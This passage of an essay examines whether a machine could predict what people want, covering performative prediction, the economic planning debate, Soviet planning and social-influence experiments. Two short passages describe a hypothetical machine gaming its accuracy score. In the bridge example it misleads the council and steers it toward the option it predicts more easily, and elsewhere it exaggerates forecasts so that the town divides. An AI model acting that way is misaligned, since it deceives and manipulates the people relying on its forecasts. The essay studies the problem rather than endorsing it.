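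Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, suggest procedures that avoid this incentive. The machine treats people's current response as fixed, adjusts its forecast to fit, and repeats. The final forecast then depends on accidents such as the starting point, rather than on a goal of the machine's own. That seems safer, but whether the town ended up with 20 or 80 per cent support would still be arbitrary.

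### Someone who does the opposite

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if the laws of physics determine everything people do. He imagined a woman whose strongest wish is to prove her predictor wrong. She has all the data and laws he has, and enough computing power to repeat his calculation. Even if he keeps his prediction secret, she can work it out and do something else.

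David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without argument, that the predictor and the woman trying to outwit him could both have enough time to finish. He has to allow for her calculation and she has to repeat his, so the longer either one calculates, the longer the other needs. Suppose each must take at least one more step than the other. If she has to stop after a million steps, he can predict her in 1,000,001, but she would then have needed 1,000,002 to outwit him. Either could finish if given enough more time than the other, but it doesn't follow that some pair of time limits would let both finish, as Scriven's argument requires.

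A superintelligence would be far more capable than a human being, so Scriven's argument gives people little protection against a secret prediction. But if the machine publishes its prediction, a person can falsify it without calculating anything, as the lamp wired to Wolpert's device does. Secrecy also ends once the machine acts, because people can infer much of the prediction from what they see, such as bulldozers arriving.

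A few people like her hardly affect a collective preference. One defiant voter in 1,000 changes the total by a tenth of a percentage point. A large organised group could shift it further, particularly if its members agreed on which predicted figure to falsify.

### Models trained on their own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues took up the problem in machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A predictive model is a formula with adjustable settings. Designers usually choose the settings that give the smallest average error on past data, assuming that new data will come from the same source. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their example, a bank's model classifies an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges him a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make him more likely to default.

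*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change what they predict. Its basic tool is a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data people would produce if a model with settings θ were in use. A model is *stable* if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that results from using the first. A model is *optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use.

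A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to the town, shows the difference between the two. Without a forecast, 70 per cent of people in the traders' street would support the bridge, and 30 per cent in the ferry families' street. A model publishes a forecast for each street. A forecast above 50 raises actual support by a fifth of the difference, and one below 50 lowers it by a fifth of the difference. The stable forecasts are 75 per cent for the traders and 25 per cent for the ferry families. If the model publishes 75 for the traders, their support rises from 70 by a fifth of 25, to 75.

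The optimal forecasts are about 83 and 17 per cent. Actual support would then be about 77 and 23 per cent, so both forecasts would be off by nearly seven points. But the average squared error in predicting individual residents falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the exaggeration pushes the two streets further apart, and people in a one-sided street are easier to predict. A machine optimised only for accuracy would therefore mislead the town slightly and divide it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A service that recommends videos can steer what people watch in a similar way.

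Organisations usually cope with changing data by repeatedly collecting new data while the current model is in use and fitting a new model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this retraining leads to a single stable model. The main condition is that ρ = εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β measures how strongly changes in the data affect the direction in which the model's settings should move, and γ measures how steeply the error rises as the settings depart from the best ones.

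Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most ρ. In the pollster's first example, ρ is 0.2, so an error of five points shrinks to one point, then to a fifth of a point. If ρ were 0.99, reducing the error tenfold could take about 230 rounds, or more than four years of weekly forecasts. In the S-shaped example, the reaction near 50 per cent is twice as large as the change in the forecast, so the weekly figures moved further and further from 50 per cent.

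Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together if the error function and the distribution map are sufficiently well behaved. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out that in general a stable model can be far from optimal, and developed methods for seeking the optimal one directly.

Optimal models are usually harder to find than stable ones, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why. You can check that a model is stable using only the data people produce while it is in use, but to check that it is optimal, you need to know how they would have reacted to every other model. A bank can try several models on different customers, but nobody can try several forecasts on the whole of humanity and start again from the same point each time.

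### How hard it is to find a stable model

Retraining can fail even when a stable answer is easy to find. If support always equals 100 per cent minus the forecast, a pollster who starts at 40 per cent and uses each result as the next forecast will alternate between 40 and 60 for ever, although a forecast of 50 per cent would come true. You might therefore hope that a better method would succeed wherever retraining fails.

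Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that this is unlikely by proving that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. Such a problem is like an enormous maze of corridors that never branch. You start at a dead end, so your corridor must have another end, and you must reach any end other than the one where you started. You can always see the next step, but there may be more steps than atoms in the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every maze.

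A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast method solves every case of such a problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone, is also PPAD-complete. The hardness result holds even when the error is a simple squared difference and people's reactions follow a straight-line formula. If the designers want a precision of 0.001 on the scale that Anagnostides and colleagues use, a ρ of about 1.07 is enough to make the problem hard. Fast methods exist if ρ is no more than 1, or above it by a tiny margin that depends on the precision.

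This is worst-case hardness again, and a single forecast isn't one of the hard cases. If the reaction is continuous, the pollster can publish 50 per cent, see whether support comes out higher or lower, and halve the range each time. Twenty rounds would bring her within about a millionth of a self-confirming figure. The difficulty arises with many linked forecasts, such as one for each of the bridge's 300 details, or with a need for extreme precision.

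Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a limit that doesn't depend on assumptions about PPAD. If a machine can find out how people react only by trying one model after another, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of settings. This holds however much computing it does between trials. A superintelligence that understood people well enough to calculate their reactions in advance could avoid the trials, but it would then have to do the PPAD-hard search inside its own computer.

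Some people react to a model strategically. A ferry family might rearrange its accounts to qualify for compensation, much as the traders could misreport their rankings to win a vote. Computer scientists already knew that finding the best rule for sorting such applicants is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that it can be hard even to find a rule that you couldn't improve by changing the decision on one kind of applicant.

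Nobody has measured ρ for a whole society's response to a machine that predicts its wishes. It may be small for settled preferences, such as not wanting to starve, and large for fashions and elections. If so, many of the most important preferences would be among the easy cases.

### Choosing among models at random

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that the hardness result can be avoided by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The method keeps the models from many rounds of training and picks one at random each time it makes predictions. The training must have *no regret*, meaning that over time its average error becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture is then stable, because no single model would do better on the data that the mixture produces.

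Their example has the same jump as the Covid forecast. A forecaster who learns only from the latest result alternates between 0 and 100 per cent for ever. If she starts at 0 and then forecasts the average of all the results so far, her forecasts are 0, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57 per cent, gradually approaching 50. The event still happens every other time. But no fixed forecast would have a smaller error on those results than 50 per cent, so a random choice among her forecasts gets closer and closer to being stable.

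The proof requires no assumption about how people react. It also covers several forecasters working at once, and people whose reactions depend on the whole history of earlier models. This is a very strong reply to the claim that human reactions are too complicated to allow any stable prediction.

Stability of this kind may be of very little use, though. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) had already shown that a program can efficiently find randomised forecasts that are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. This works however people react, provided the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the other facts about people that the program uses. The paper also gave an example in which such forecasts are useless.

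Suppose an event's real chance is one percentage point higher than the published forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower when it is above 50. No single forecast can then be right, though a forecaster who chooses at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it will be right on average, or calibrated. But her forecasts are the least informative possible, with an expected squared error of about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50 per cent for a fair coin toss. If she published 0 or 100 per cent instead, the event would become almost certain not to happen or almost certain to happen, and her expected squared error would be only 0.01.

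Random mixtures also suit some decisions much better than others. Farina and Perdomo discuss schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A school system makes thousands of these predictions, so an average over many of them is meaningful. But the town will build its bridge only once. If the random choice produces a forecast that leads the council to build the wrong bridge, it helps little that the forecasts would have been fair on average over a thousand similar towns.

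### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Boeken and colleagues have a different remedy for the Covid problem. The forecaster can say that there will be few cases if officials impose distancing and many if they don't. The officials read this, impose distancing, and there are few cases. The forecast affected their decision, but both halves of it are still correct. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects temperatures under several scenarios for pollution, instead of predicting how much the world will pollute.

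This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action named in it, and if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues proved that if all you know is which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when its stated conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

A machine could use the same method for preferences. It might forecast that 70 per cent of residents would be glad of a road bridge ten years after it opened, and that 55 per cent would be glad of a footbridge. The council's choice won't make either forecast wrong, but people can react to the forecast itself. A resident who reads that she'll come to like the road bridge may warm to it at once, or may resent the prediction and campaign against the bridge for years. The machine could add her reaction to its list of conditions,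 but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts, and ten require 1,024.

Conditional forecasts can also give the machine an incentive to mislead. If the council builds the footbridge, nobody will find out whether the forecast for the road bridge was right. Suppose the machine's designers reward it for accuracy, and it can predict reactions to the footbridge more easily. It could then earn a better score by making the road bridge look terrible, so that the council builds the footbridge. Boeken and colleagues proved that the usual scoring rules don't in general reward correct forecasts here, even when the conditions block every way the forecast could affect the outcome. One of their solutions ties part of the reward to how well the decision turns out for the person who makes it, but that helps only when the council already knows what it wants to achieve.

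### When a correct forecast does harm

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two kinds of hospital model. One estimates a patient's risk of dying. If the risk looks high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and offer only supportive care, and the patient dies as predicted. The other estimates the risk that a patient will soon be back in hospital. If that risk looks high, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays at home. The first model's prediction may therefore come true because it contributed to the death, while the second's turns out false because it helped the patient.

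The same can happen with what people want. Suppose a trusted machine predicts that most people care little about strangers. People who believe it see no reason to give because they expect few others to, and the next year's data match the prediction. If the machine had predicted that most people were generous, the data might have matched that instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data people produce in response to such a model never provide a reason to doubt it.

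De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, think it is a mistake to look for a stable point. Drawing on 15 years of applying machine learning in government, they argue that a model and the people it affects will keep changing each other for as long as the model is in use. They think an institution should keep watching the effects and adjusting the model, and should ask only whether it does better than current practice. This is sensible advice for a prosecutor's office, which can change its model next year. It is less useful for deciding whether to let a superintelligence reshape the world, because people might get to make only a few adjustments. Judging what is better than current practice also requires a standard, which De Unánue and Sobrino leave to the people with a stake in the result.

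A weaker form of Morgenstern's doubt therefore still holds. Usually, at least one forecast of what people will want would remain correct after they reacted to it. But there may be several such forecasts, and a machine designed only to be accurate would have no basis for choosing the one in which people are generous. It could describe the possible futures and ask people which they would choose before announcing a forecast, but it would still need a rule for combining their answers.

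## The dispute over whether an economy can be planned by computer

Economists have argued for a century about a practical version of the same problem. Steel that goes into a bridge can't also go into ploughs, so every economy needs a way to decide whether people want the bridge or the ploughs more. The *socialist calculation debate* is about whether a planning office could decide this without markets. It matters here because the Soviet Union spent decades trying to do so.

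### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920. He accepted that a socialist state could let people buy bread and shoes, and so learn something about what consumers want. His objection was about the things used to make bread and shoes.

In his own example, planners are considering whether to build a railway. They can list what it would use, such as steel, land and engineers' time, and what it would save in coal and labour, but they need a common unit to compare the two lists. A capitalist uses money prices, which exist because owners of steel and land sell to whoever bids most. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody bids for them, so they have no real prices and the planners can't tell whether the railway is worth building.

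The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that prices don't have to come from private owners. A planning board could announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to choose whatever mix of materials was cheapest. The board would raise the price if managers asked for more steel than there was, and lower it if steel piled up. In an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age.

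Friedrich Hayek, who had worked with Mises in Vienna, objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that equations are useless without the necessary data, which no planner ever has. Much of it is scattered among millions of people. A ferryman knows that one landing silts up every March, and a warehouse keeper knows that half her floor is empty until Friday. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price of tin rises and people everywhere use less of it, without needing to know which of the two happened.

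Some of the knowledge is also *tacit*: people can use it but can't put it into words. A boatbuilder may feel that a plank is about to split without being able to explain it on a form. Other knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. The town won't know the cheapest way to build its bridge until several builders compete for the job. Hayek made this last argument most fully in a 1968 lecture, which described competition as a way of discovering things.

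A superintelligence would find some of these problems easier than others. Phones and sensors could collect much of the scattered knowledge within seconds. Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than it was in 1945, because machine-learning systems can learn a skill from recordings of people using it. But some knowledge doesn't exist until people discover it by trading, so the machine would have to predict what they would discover. That might be easy for a slightly faster ferry but very hard for a product nobody has tried.

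People often conflate Hayek's objection with the computing objection, according to an essay from C4SS, a think tank of anarchists who favour markets. Hayek's objection would stand even if computers were infinitely fast, while the computing objection would stand even if every fact were already in a database.

### Planning as arithmetic

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised *linear programming* while working on production problems in the plywood industry. It is a method for getting the most out of limited resources when twice the output takes twice the inputs.

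Say the town's boatyard has 90 planks and 50 hours of labour. A bench takes one plank and one hour, and a boat takes three planks and one hour. If the town counts a boat as worth two benches, the best plan is 30 benches and 20 boats, worth 70 benches. Making only benches would give 50, and making only boats would give the equivalent of 60.

The calculation also produces a kind of price. With two extra planks, the yard could make one more boat and one fewer bench, a gain worth one bench. So each plank is worth half a bench, even though nobody has bought or sold a plank. Economists call this a *shadow price*. Shadow prices are a good answer to Mises because they let a planner compare steel with land without any owners bidding for either.

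But it only works once somebody has decided how many benches a boat is worth. If a boat is worth four benches instead of two, the best plan is 30 boats and no benches, and the shadow price of a plank changes too.

### How long the calculation takes

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take to plan a whole economy this way. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting particular ball bearings and sizes of brown shoe separately. In 2012 good commercial software could solve a linear programme with 12 million unknowns in a few minutes, but Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second.

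A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone who is cold in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same coat in two places as two products. With 12 million products and only 1,000 locations, that makes 12 billion unknowns. The best guarantee for the methods of the time was that the work grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of unknowns. Multiplying the unknowns by a thousand would therefore multiply the time by about 30 billion, so a one-second calculation would take roughly a thousand years.

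In Shalizi's formula, computing time depends on precision only through a logarithm, so accepting an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the time. Planning each location separately would save far more time. If the 1,000 locations were independent, the computer could plan them one after another in about 17 minutes, but they compete for the same workers and fuel. Separate planners could allow for this by watching one another's prices and stocks, but Shalizi points out that they would then look very much like firms in a market.

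Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is now out of date. Progress was already rapid before 2012. Martin Grötschel, an expert on optimisation, calculated that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003, and better algorithms contributed more to this than faster machines. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method for linear programming whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37. This would cut the thousand years to about five months, but the method relies on ways of multiplying huge tables of numbers that are impractical on real computers.

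In a reply to his critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012), Shalizi called the obstacle to planning one of "complexity, not computability" and expected the range of problems that planners could solve to grow with computing power. His estimate therefore supports only the claim that the calculation takes too long, not that planning is impossible in principle. A superintelligence with better algorithms and hardware would weaken that claim further.

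A planning computer would have more trouble with products whose inputs don't rise in proportion to output. Half a bridge carries no traffic, for example, and a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with one passenger as with a hundred. Fixed costs like these are common, and no known method can quickly solve every plan that includes them.

### Cockshott and Cottrell's shortcut

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, are the best-known defenders of planning by computer. In their 1993 book *Towards a New Socialism*, they argued that computers of the time could do the calculations needed to plan a national economy.

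Cockshott's method starts with a list of the goods people are to have and calculates what is needed to make them. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. If the town wants 100 tonnes of steel for its bridge, it needs 50 tonnes of coal. Mining that coal takes another 5 tonnes of steel, which takes another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. Each round adds a twentieth as much of each as the round before, so the totals soon settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 tonnes of coal.

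The calculation is quick because most products use only a few others directly. With 12 million products, 100 inputs for each and 20 rounds of correction, it takes 24 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a minute.

Shalizi objects that this isn't the planning problem, because the method assumes that somebody has already decided how much of everything to make and that there is only one way to make each thing. In the boatyard, it would give the number of planks needed for 30 benches and 20 boats, but not whether to make them. Shalizi acknowledges that Cockshott poses the full problem in later papers, but says he doesn't deal with how much harder it is. Shalizi is right that adding up the inputs is the easy part, but Soviet planners failed at it for decades, so the estimate still has some value.

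### The linear programming result of November 2026

Since 1979 mathematicians have had methods for linear programming that are guaranteed to finish in manageable time. But as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the guarantee depended on how many digits the numbers had. If a planner replaced 0.5 tonnes of coal with 0.5038172, the guaranteed limit on arithmetic steps rose, even though the economy was no bigger.

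On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming, which removes this dependence. The number of steps is limited by a fixed power of the number of unknowns and constraints, however long the numbers are. This settles one of the most famous open problems in optimisation.

The result changes much less for a planner. In Shalizi's formula, extra digits already added little computing time, and most of the time came from the number of products. A strongly polynomial algorithm could also be far too slow, since one that took n^10 steps would need more than 10^70 steps with 12 million unknowns. The result also doesn't help with fixed costs or with working out what a boat is worth.

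Planners' usual tool, the *simplex method*, was fast anyway. The American mathematician George Dantzig invented it in the 1940s. It treats the possible plans as a solid with many flat sides and moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine, in *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), that the method "has always run fast".

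Another OpenAI result from the same day, which Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, proved that some of these solids have corners connected only by enormously long paths. The textbook simplex method therefore can't be fast in every case. But the smallest solid in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so no planner will ever meet this worst case. Huiberts adds that working software doesn't follow the textbook method anyway.

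### Markets can't solve the equations either

Markets may also struggle to solve the equations that planners find hard. A *market equilibrium* is a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly as much of everything as others want to sell. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used a fixed-point theorem in 1954 to prove that one exists under standard assumptions, but that doesn't make it easy to find. Results from 2006 imply that when people want goods in fixed proportions, such as one boat with two oars, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, like finding a stable prediction. Finding one is much easier if people readily switch to something else when a price goes up.

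The computer scientist Kamal Jain summed up the implication: "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." Even the millions of brains working at once in a market can't make up for exponential growth in the computation required. The same limit applies to Lange's planning board. According to Shalizi, calculating the best prices is, as far as anyone knows, as hard as calculating the best plan.

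Even a rough equilibrium may be hard to find. Fortnow (2026) lists "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among the OpenAI results in *OpenAI Math Collection*. Theorists had wanted such a theorem because it would help show that some equilibria are hard to find in the worst case, even if it is enough for nearly everyone to be nearly satisfied.

So real markets presumably reach some other outcome. In a model by the economist Robert Axtell, people trade in pairs whenever both gain. Shalizi reports that the time this takes grows only as the square of the number of goods, more slowly than for any central method known in 2012. But the final prices depend on who trades with whom first, which is another case of path dependence. Most people accept this, and shops usually have plenty of bread even though nobody has computed the equilibrium price of flour.

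That is encouraging for anyone who hopes a machine could approximate what people want. It also means critics can't fairly demand a perfect solution from a computer when the market doesn't provide one.

### What Soviet planners actually did

The Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, relied on *material balances*. For each important product, officials drew up a sheet listing the supply from output, stocks and imports on one side and the planned uses on the other. If the planned uses of steel exceeded the supply, they could raise the steel target. But making more steel would take more coal, which would unbalance the coal sheet, and producing more coal would take more steel.

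The sheets would have matched after 20 rounds of correction, but officials working by hand rarely had time for more than a few. They more often told factories to make do with less steel, or cut the supply for uses that mattered less to the leadership, usually consumer goods. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) calls the manual system "kind of a trainwreck".

Gosplan drew up about 2,000 balances for an economy with 12 million products, so one balance might cover thousands of kinds of shoe. Better mathematics didn't remove the need for good data. Said repeats a researcher's complaint, from a 1973 book on Soviet planning, that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent modelling.

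Factory managers falsified some of the data. A manager who beat his target could expect a higher one the next year, so he had an incentive to hide what his factory could do and to ask for more materials than it needed. This is another example of feedforward. Managers also took their targets literally. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured output by weight.

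The system did much better when the leadership badly wanted a few things and could count them. It produced tanks, steel and rockets in huge quantities. It did poorly with shoes, because people wanted many sizes and styles and had no good way to tell the factory which ones.

Gosplan's record is better evidence about information and incentives than about what a superintelligence could compute. A faster computer would have planned for the same targets using the same false reports. A superintelligence might catch many of the lies by comparing a factory's reports with its electricity use or satellite pictures of its yard. But it would still need to know what chandeliers are for, and how much people want them compared with shoes.

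### Somebody has to choose the weights

Shalizi considers choosing an objective the deeper problem. An objective is a score that determines how many towels are worth one more nappy, and without one a planner can't choose between two workable plans. Kantorovich avoided the question by assuming a "given assortment", in which the planner makes as much as possible in proportions fixed in advance, but somebody still has to choose those proportions.

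No human being, not even a dictator, could supply all the weights. Weighting 12 billion items at one per second, day and night, would take about 380 years. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, and each detail would involve further choices about whose wants matter.

A superintelligence could fill in the details in moments. It might infer from people's shopping and conversation how each of them would trade towels against nappies, and most people would probably be happy to let it. A machine could therefore largely overcome the problem that the size of the list poses for human planners. But where people disagree, it would still need a rule for combining their preferences.

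Firms avoid much of this trouble because they can aim at profit. Shalizi quotes a thought experiment by Herbert Simon in which a visitor from Mars looks at Earth through a telescope that shows organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green, because most people work inside organisations, where managers coordinate the work. So planning is common even under capitalism, but each firm plans for a narrow purpose and can look up the prices of whatever it buys and sells.

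Shalizi also doubts that a plan would satisfy people even if everybody had voted for it, because people guess wrongly about what they'll enjoy and what a plan will lead to. They need a way to report these mistakes afterwards, and a shop full of unsold goods is a very clear signal. He doesn't insist that the feedback must come from a market, but he knew of no alternative that was as rich and easy to use.

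### What economists say about AI

In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Project Syndicate, 2023), Daron Acemoglu suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the situation, even if Hayek was right that decentralised economies are better.

In *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism*, also from 2023, Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela rejected the idea that AI makes planning feasible. They argue that faster processing doesn't solve the main problem. In their view, knowledge of what steel or land is worth arises only when owners trade, so without that trade a computer would have nothing relevant to process.

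Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig came closer to Acemoglu's suggestion in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI makes central control more attractive because it can turn local know-how into data that an organisation can own and move, and can process far more of that data in one place. They write mainly about who makes decisions within and between firms, and don't claim that one computer could run everything.

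These positions conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a good case about knowledge that people already have, while Boettke and Candela are mostly concerned with knowledge that trading creates. A machine could try to get around their objection by letting people bid for things and learning from the bids, but however well it did this, it would be running a market.

Participants in *Central planning is intractable*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Shalizi's essay, asked what the essay implied for AI. One thought an AI could almost certainly do better than use the existing financial system. That may well be true of producing goods, since an AI could invent better machines and waste less. It is less obviously true of finding out what people want, because the financial system's main advantage there is that people have to give something up to get what they ask for.

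### What prices leave out

Economic planning is a useful comparison because prices reveal something about what people want. If a trader pays £3 to cross the river when she could have spent it on lunch, she has shown that she wants the crossing more.

But in a market, people's wants count in proportion to the money they can spend. Suppose one seat is left on the last ferry. A trader would pay £40 for it to get home for a football match, while a widow who needs to reach the hospital has only £4. The trader gets the seat. Shalizi compares this weighting to a planner's objective, because both determine whose wants count for more, and he doesn't find the result attractive. A more equal distribution of money would make prices a better guide to what people want. But markets can't determine how equal it should be, since prices depend on how money is already distributed.

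Other things people care about have no price. Economists can estimate from house prices what people will pay for quiet, but nobody can buy a fairer town. The council could ask the ferry families how much money they'd accept for losing their living, but a poor family might take £5,000 for a loss that a rich one wouldn't accept for £500,000. Some families might refuse any sum because they think the town has no right to take their living away.

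Mises saw in 1920 that calculating in money leaves out some things people value. When engineers work out whether a hydroelectric scheme will pay, he wrote, the beauty of the waterfall it would destroy doesn't appear in the sums. He didn't think this mattered much, because people can weigh beauty against money directly once they know what the scheme would cost. That may be true of one person, but the people of a town will disagree about how much the waterfall is worth, and there is no market price to settle it.

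## Experiments on how people change one another's preferences

In the invented town where each newcomer copied an earlier resident, opinion could settle almost anywhere. To find out whether real people behave like that, you'd need to run the same society several times from the same starting point. Since 2004 sociologists have done this on a small scale by randomly splitting a website's visitors into groups that can't see one another.

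### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the best-known of these experiments, the Music Lab, and reported it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly young Americans. Visitors could play any song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it free. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song in every world started with no downloads.

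The songs had to be new to people, so Salganik and colleagues left out bands that had toured widely, and showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of the bands. When asked about a band that didn't exist, more than 15 per cent of visitors claimed to have heard of it, which is a small reason to be cautious about stated preferences.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different visitors. In the autumn of 2004, the site showed the songs in a grid, in random order. That winter, it showed people in the eight worlds a single column of songs, with the most downloaded at the top. Each run had about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the independent group, who saw no download counts.

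Influence made success more unequal. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports coefficients from 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the worlds with the sorted column. The independent group in the sorted-column run had a coefficient of only 0.19.

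It also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's share of downloads in two worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. A song with 6 per cent of the downloads in one world and 2 per cent in another, for example, differs by four points. Any two groups of 700 people will differ a little by chance, so they also split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured how far the halves differed. In both runs, the worlds differed more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher with the sorted column than with the grid, although chance alone would produce a rise that large about 6 per cent of the time.

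Songs that did well in the independent group still usually did well elsewhere. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", a song that ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that nobody could remove this unpredictability by learning more about the songs or the people. That conclusion is slightly too strong if the predictor is a superintelligence, which might work out a world's chart in advance if it knew each visitor's tastes and the order in which they would arrive. But the experiment does show that knowing the population's tastes isn't enough to predict the chart.

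The winter run also mixed the influence of other people's choices with the influence of a song's position on the page. Nearly half the visitors to those worlds played whichever song was most popular at the time, compared with about a fifth in the grid worlds. Some of them presumably clicked on it only because it was at the top. Shops and search engines also put popular things first, so the result is still realistic, but it probably exaggerates how much people wanted to copy others.

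### Which chart shows what people want?

Averaging each song's rank over the eight worlds gives a very stable chart. Salganik and Watts report a correlation of 0.93 between the two runs' average ranks, where 1 would be a perfect match. They suspect that the average over thousands of worlds would closely follow the songs' underlying appeal. Record companies can't observe thousands of worlds, but an AI that could simulate people well enough might be able to. It might similarly simulate the woman on the riverbank hearing her arguments in different orders.

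Whether a machine should filter out social influence depends on why people copy. A visitor without time to play all 48 songs may use popularity as a rough guide to quality. In that case copying is a shortcut that sometimes goes wrong, and the independent chart is a better guide to what she'd enjoy. But people also like to know the songs their friends know. Then a song's popularity is part of what makes it worth having, and a machine that filtered out everyone's influence would remove something they want. Salganik and Watts mention both motives and say they are often hard to tell apart in practice.

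They also repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. These visitors had different tastes and liked the songs less, but they still followed the crowd, and success in their two worlds was about as unequal as before. It was somewhat more predictable, perhaps because they played about seven songs each, compared with three or four for the earlier visitors, and so were less likely to miss good songs. If so, some of the arbitrariness came from people trying so few songs.

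Individual songs fared differently with the new audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half of the chart in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. So a machine that learned from one group how influence works could apply much of that to another, but it would have to learn the new group's tastes separately.

### False popularity

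*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment that reversed the song chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and then let 12,207 people continue listening and downloading. For most songs the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, however, and people downloaded less music overall, as you'd expect if the site kept steering them towards songs they didn't much like.

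A single fake vote can change how other people vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) followed 101,281 comments over five months on a website where users post comments on the news and vote them up or down. They gave some comments, chosen at random, one fake vote as soon as they appeared, and left others alone as a control group. A fake upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average.

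Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users voted those comments back up. The herding also depended on the topic and on whether readers regarded the commenter as a friend or an enemy. Taylor's own summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), describes the result as path dependence in ratings. The experiment is good evidence of that, but the stakes were tiny, and someone who votes on a stranger's comment has hardly formed a preference.

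The recovery of the best songs suggests that some mistakes correct themselves. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) re-examined earlier experiments in which people had at first seen information heavily favouring the worse option. In all of them, the better option became more popular over time. He then ran a new experiment with enough choices for each trial to settle, and the better option finished ahead in every trial.

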